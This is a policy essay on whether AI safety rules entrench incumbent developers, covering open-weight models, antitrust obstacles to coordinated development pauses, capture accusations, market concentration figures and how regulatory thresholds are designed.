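Some safety rules would be impossible for open-weight developers to follow. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that nobody will remove the safeguards. A law that required every developer to do both would leave the market to companies that keep their weights private. Lawmakers might still propose such a law out of sincere concern for safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants America to develop more open-weight models but warns that users can often remove their safeguards easily.

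The commercial motive has become stronger as competitors have improved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the large American developers are raising the alarm while Chinese open-weight models are undercutting them on price. This competition cannot have started the warnings, because Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, well before Chinese models seriously threatened its business. It could, however, influence which rules the companies now support.

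### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's call for a joint slowdown raised a legal problem, because competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

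Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Companies would have to commit to pausing, share dangerous results with one another, check that the others had stopped, and penalise anyone who cheated. All of this would help a court find that an agreement existed.

Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, when a model fails a safety test, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but no company can rely on the others to stop. A formal agreement solves that problem but greatly increases the legal risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to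 defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Even a company that expected to win might want to avoid years of litigation and the risk of triple damages. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such suit, which accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

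Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that they needed no waiver. Felstead's analysis exposes a weakness in this advice. A court might condemn a binding agreement to stop, even though each company can lawfully stop on its own.

The companies have nevertheless found little sympathy in Washington. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Critics on the left agree with the administration.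 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

A joint slowdown could save the companies money. According to the Patriot Post, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and OpenAI is on course to lose about $14 billion this year. Developers spend much of their money keeping up with one another, so an agreement to train new models less often would cut their costs whether or not it made anyone safer.

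A slowdown by the leaders alone would let others catch up. Hedlin cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the leaders alone paused for six months, they could lose most or all of that lead. A rule that also stopped the companies trailing them would protect them much better from competition. A slowdown that binds only the companies proposing it therefore looks less like a cartel than one that Congress imposes on everybody at their request. But the wider version may be the only one that reduces the danger.

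AI developers may not need a general exemption from antitrust law to work together on safety. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to do so. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation from collusion. An article in Lawfare suggests a limited safe harbour, modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

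Felstead would prefer a statute that makes developers stop at defined capability thresholds. A company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Elected legislators, rather than the companies, would also choose the thresholds. He thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon, and in the meantime wants the Justice Department and the FTC to explain which safety agreements they would weigh on their merits. He opposes any general exemption from antitrust law. That seems right, because a broad exemption would rely on the companies' good faith, which their critics doubt.

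### What the accusation leaves out

A company that can afford to train a frontier model can almost certainly afford the $2 million compliance bill in the example. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $139 million, and compliance would add 1.4%.

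This reply works only for companies that train their own models from scratch. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model might spend a few million dollars in total, and a $2 million cost could stop it. How much safety rules restrict competition therefore depends heavily on whether they apply to companies that build on other people's models.

The lobbying record is also hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers generally want strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which applied only to the largest models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the technology industry fighting "even this narrow regulatory intervention". Meta's opposition fits the accusation, since Meta was publishing its weights and had more to lose from the bill. But OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models private and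 could easily have afforded to comply, so they would have had good reason to support the bill if they had expected it to protect them.

Accusing others of capture can be good for business. A company that opposes a bill because it would cost money will sound more public-spirited if it says the bill protects Anthropic. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found venture capitalists and AI founders in San Francisco delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Yandle's alliance can also form among opponents of safety rules, with sincere believers in open science making the argument and investors in lightly regulated companies collecting the profits.

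That does not make the accusation false, just as a developer's commercial motive does not make a safety rule bad. It helps to ask what the accuser would do instead. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Someone who worries about capture and also takes the risks seriously would probably hold a position like this.

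Sacks proposes product liability as an alternative. It needs no licensing office for companies to influence, and it costs little to a company whose products do no harm, but it works mainly after the damage is done. A company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a catastrophe much less than an ordinary accident. Europe's strict liability rules for software, which apply from 9 December, add to the AI Act rather than replace it.

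### Safety as a way round existing law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They argue that companies try to escape existing law and keep new law weak by using techniques they present as protecting privacy or safety. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the makers of file-sharing programs had designed their software to get around copyright law.

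One example is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information. If encrypted data does not count as personal, privacy laws may not apply, even though the companies still learn how to influence customers. Such a deal also favours large companies, because it is valuable only to those that already hold a lot of data.

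Yew and Judge also examine tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety frameworks. They also describe the science as too young for detailed law, as Anthropic did when it commented on SB 1047. The two statements are compatible, because a company can revise a poor test within weeks while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. But together they imply that companies should govern themselves for now, and the need for more research can always be a reason to extend that period.

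The resulting laws only partly support this theory. In 2021 Google told the European Union that privacy techniques would make it hard to show compliance with proposed rules on training data. The final AI Act contains no explicit exemption for those techniques. Google also asked legislators to leave open-source software out of the Act, and they did, with exceptions for uses such as high-risk systems. In California, SB 53 turned voluntary frameworks and tests into legal duties. These measures gave companies useful arguments, but legislators did not always accept them.

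Yew and Judge do not say that the techniques fail to protect people, and most of their examples of avoiding existing law concern privacy and copyright, not catastrophic risk. Birhane and colleagues found many news reports of companies evading or stretching existing law, but did not test whether safety language made doing so easier.

The request for an antitrust exemption fits Yew and Judge's general concern better than most of their own examples do, because developers asked for release from an existing law and gave safety as the reason. They have not received the exemption so far.

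### Where concentration has grown

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found that several layers of the AI industry were highly concentrated, and traced this to the structure of the technology. They see regulation as a remedy, arguing that competition rules that apply in advance would help other companies build on AI and would work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, is less concerned. He argues that partnerships between technology platforms and developers are mostly an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply money and computing power and developers supply the models. The two papers disagree about the remedy, but safety rules are not the source of the concentration in either argument.

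Figures that the companies have announced show how fast the sums grew:

| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's capital spending | $52.5 billion (2024) | $91.4 billion (2025) | 74% |
| Meta's capital spending | $39.2 billion (2024) | $72.2 billion (2025) | 84% |
| Anthropic's valuation | $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $380 billion (February 2026) | 518% |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion (March 2025) | $730 billion (February 2026, before new investment) | 143% |

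Nearly all of this growth came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so compliance costs under that law cannot have caused it. Alphabet accepted more rules than Meta, because its subsidiary Google signed the European Union's Code of Practice and Meta refused, but Meta's capital spending grew slightly faster. Not all of that money went on AI, but both companies needed many more data centres for AI.

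Anthropic, which had made some of the most detailed pledges, had the largest rise in value. The pledges may have attracted investors and customers, but the rise could also be explained by revenue that was growing very quickly because people wanted its models. xAI had weak pledges and a much weaker safety record, and experts later gave it a failing grade, but it was not short of money or computing power. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 billion and had ended 2025 with computing power equal to more than a million Nvidia H100 chips.

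Capital and technical ability therefore explain the pattern better than rules or pledges do. The evidence cannot rule out a smaller effect from rules or pledges, particularly for Anthropic, whose reputation for caution may have won it customers. It is also of little use for predicting what stricter laws would do, because the American ones are so new. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. In a few years, researchers could check whether fewer new companies train large models after such laws take effect, and whether medium-sized developers are more likely to sell themselves to larger ones.

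Chinese developers complicate any claim that a few American companies are closing off the market. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen among the most capable open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for developers who want a model they can download and modify. These models limit what American companies can charge, at least for tasks that do not need the best model. They do less to reduce the leading companies' control over the most advanced capabilities or those companies' influence over American rules.

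### Which rules protect incumbents

A threshold protects small companies only if it is updated as the technology changes. Ball warns that a fixed computing-power threshold will gradually cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the $139 million training run would cost about $35 million after four years. Fixed thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Ball notes that some did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability after the initial training. He would regulate companies instead of individual models. SB 53 partly does this by adding a revenue test, which cheaper computing does not weaken.

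Fixed costs matter less when a rule mainly requires developers to provide information. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about how developers work, such as registering a model or reporting incidents, from rules about what they may build or release. They accept that a threshold based on cost or computing power is a crude measure of danger. But if a registration rule covers the wrong company, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that requires months of outside testing needs a more careful threshold, or fees that rise with revenue so that small developers pay less than Google.

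The effect of safety rules also depends on which companies in the supply chain have to comply. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, weak safety standards that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels. Exempting large general-purpose developers could therefore make AI less safe, as well as being unfair to the smaller companies that depend on them.

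Discretion favours companies that officials already know, including those with government contracts, so published criteria and a right of appeal are especially valuable to newcomers.

Liability rules can protect either large developers or small ones. Ordinary liability costs a careful start-up little, but Ball proposes shielding developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they accept oversight by a private body. If certification by that body cost every company the same, large developers could afford the protection and small ones would remain exposed to lawsuits. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, which might bring the price down, and regulators could also require them to charge small companies less.

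How safety rules treat open-weight models probably affects competition the most. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would in practice ban open weights. A narrower rule could require them to test a model with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights only if that version proved dangerous. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for open-weight developers, and conditions like these could decide who qualifies. An American rule of either kind would not remove the Chinese models that people have already downloaded. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees their popularity as a sign of how little safeguards under a developer's control can achieve. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would benefit the developers of closed American models the most, so Congress should demand particularly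 good evidence of danger before doing so.
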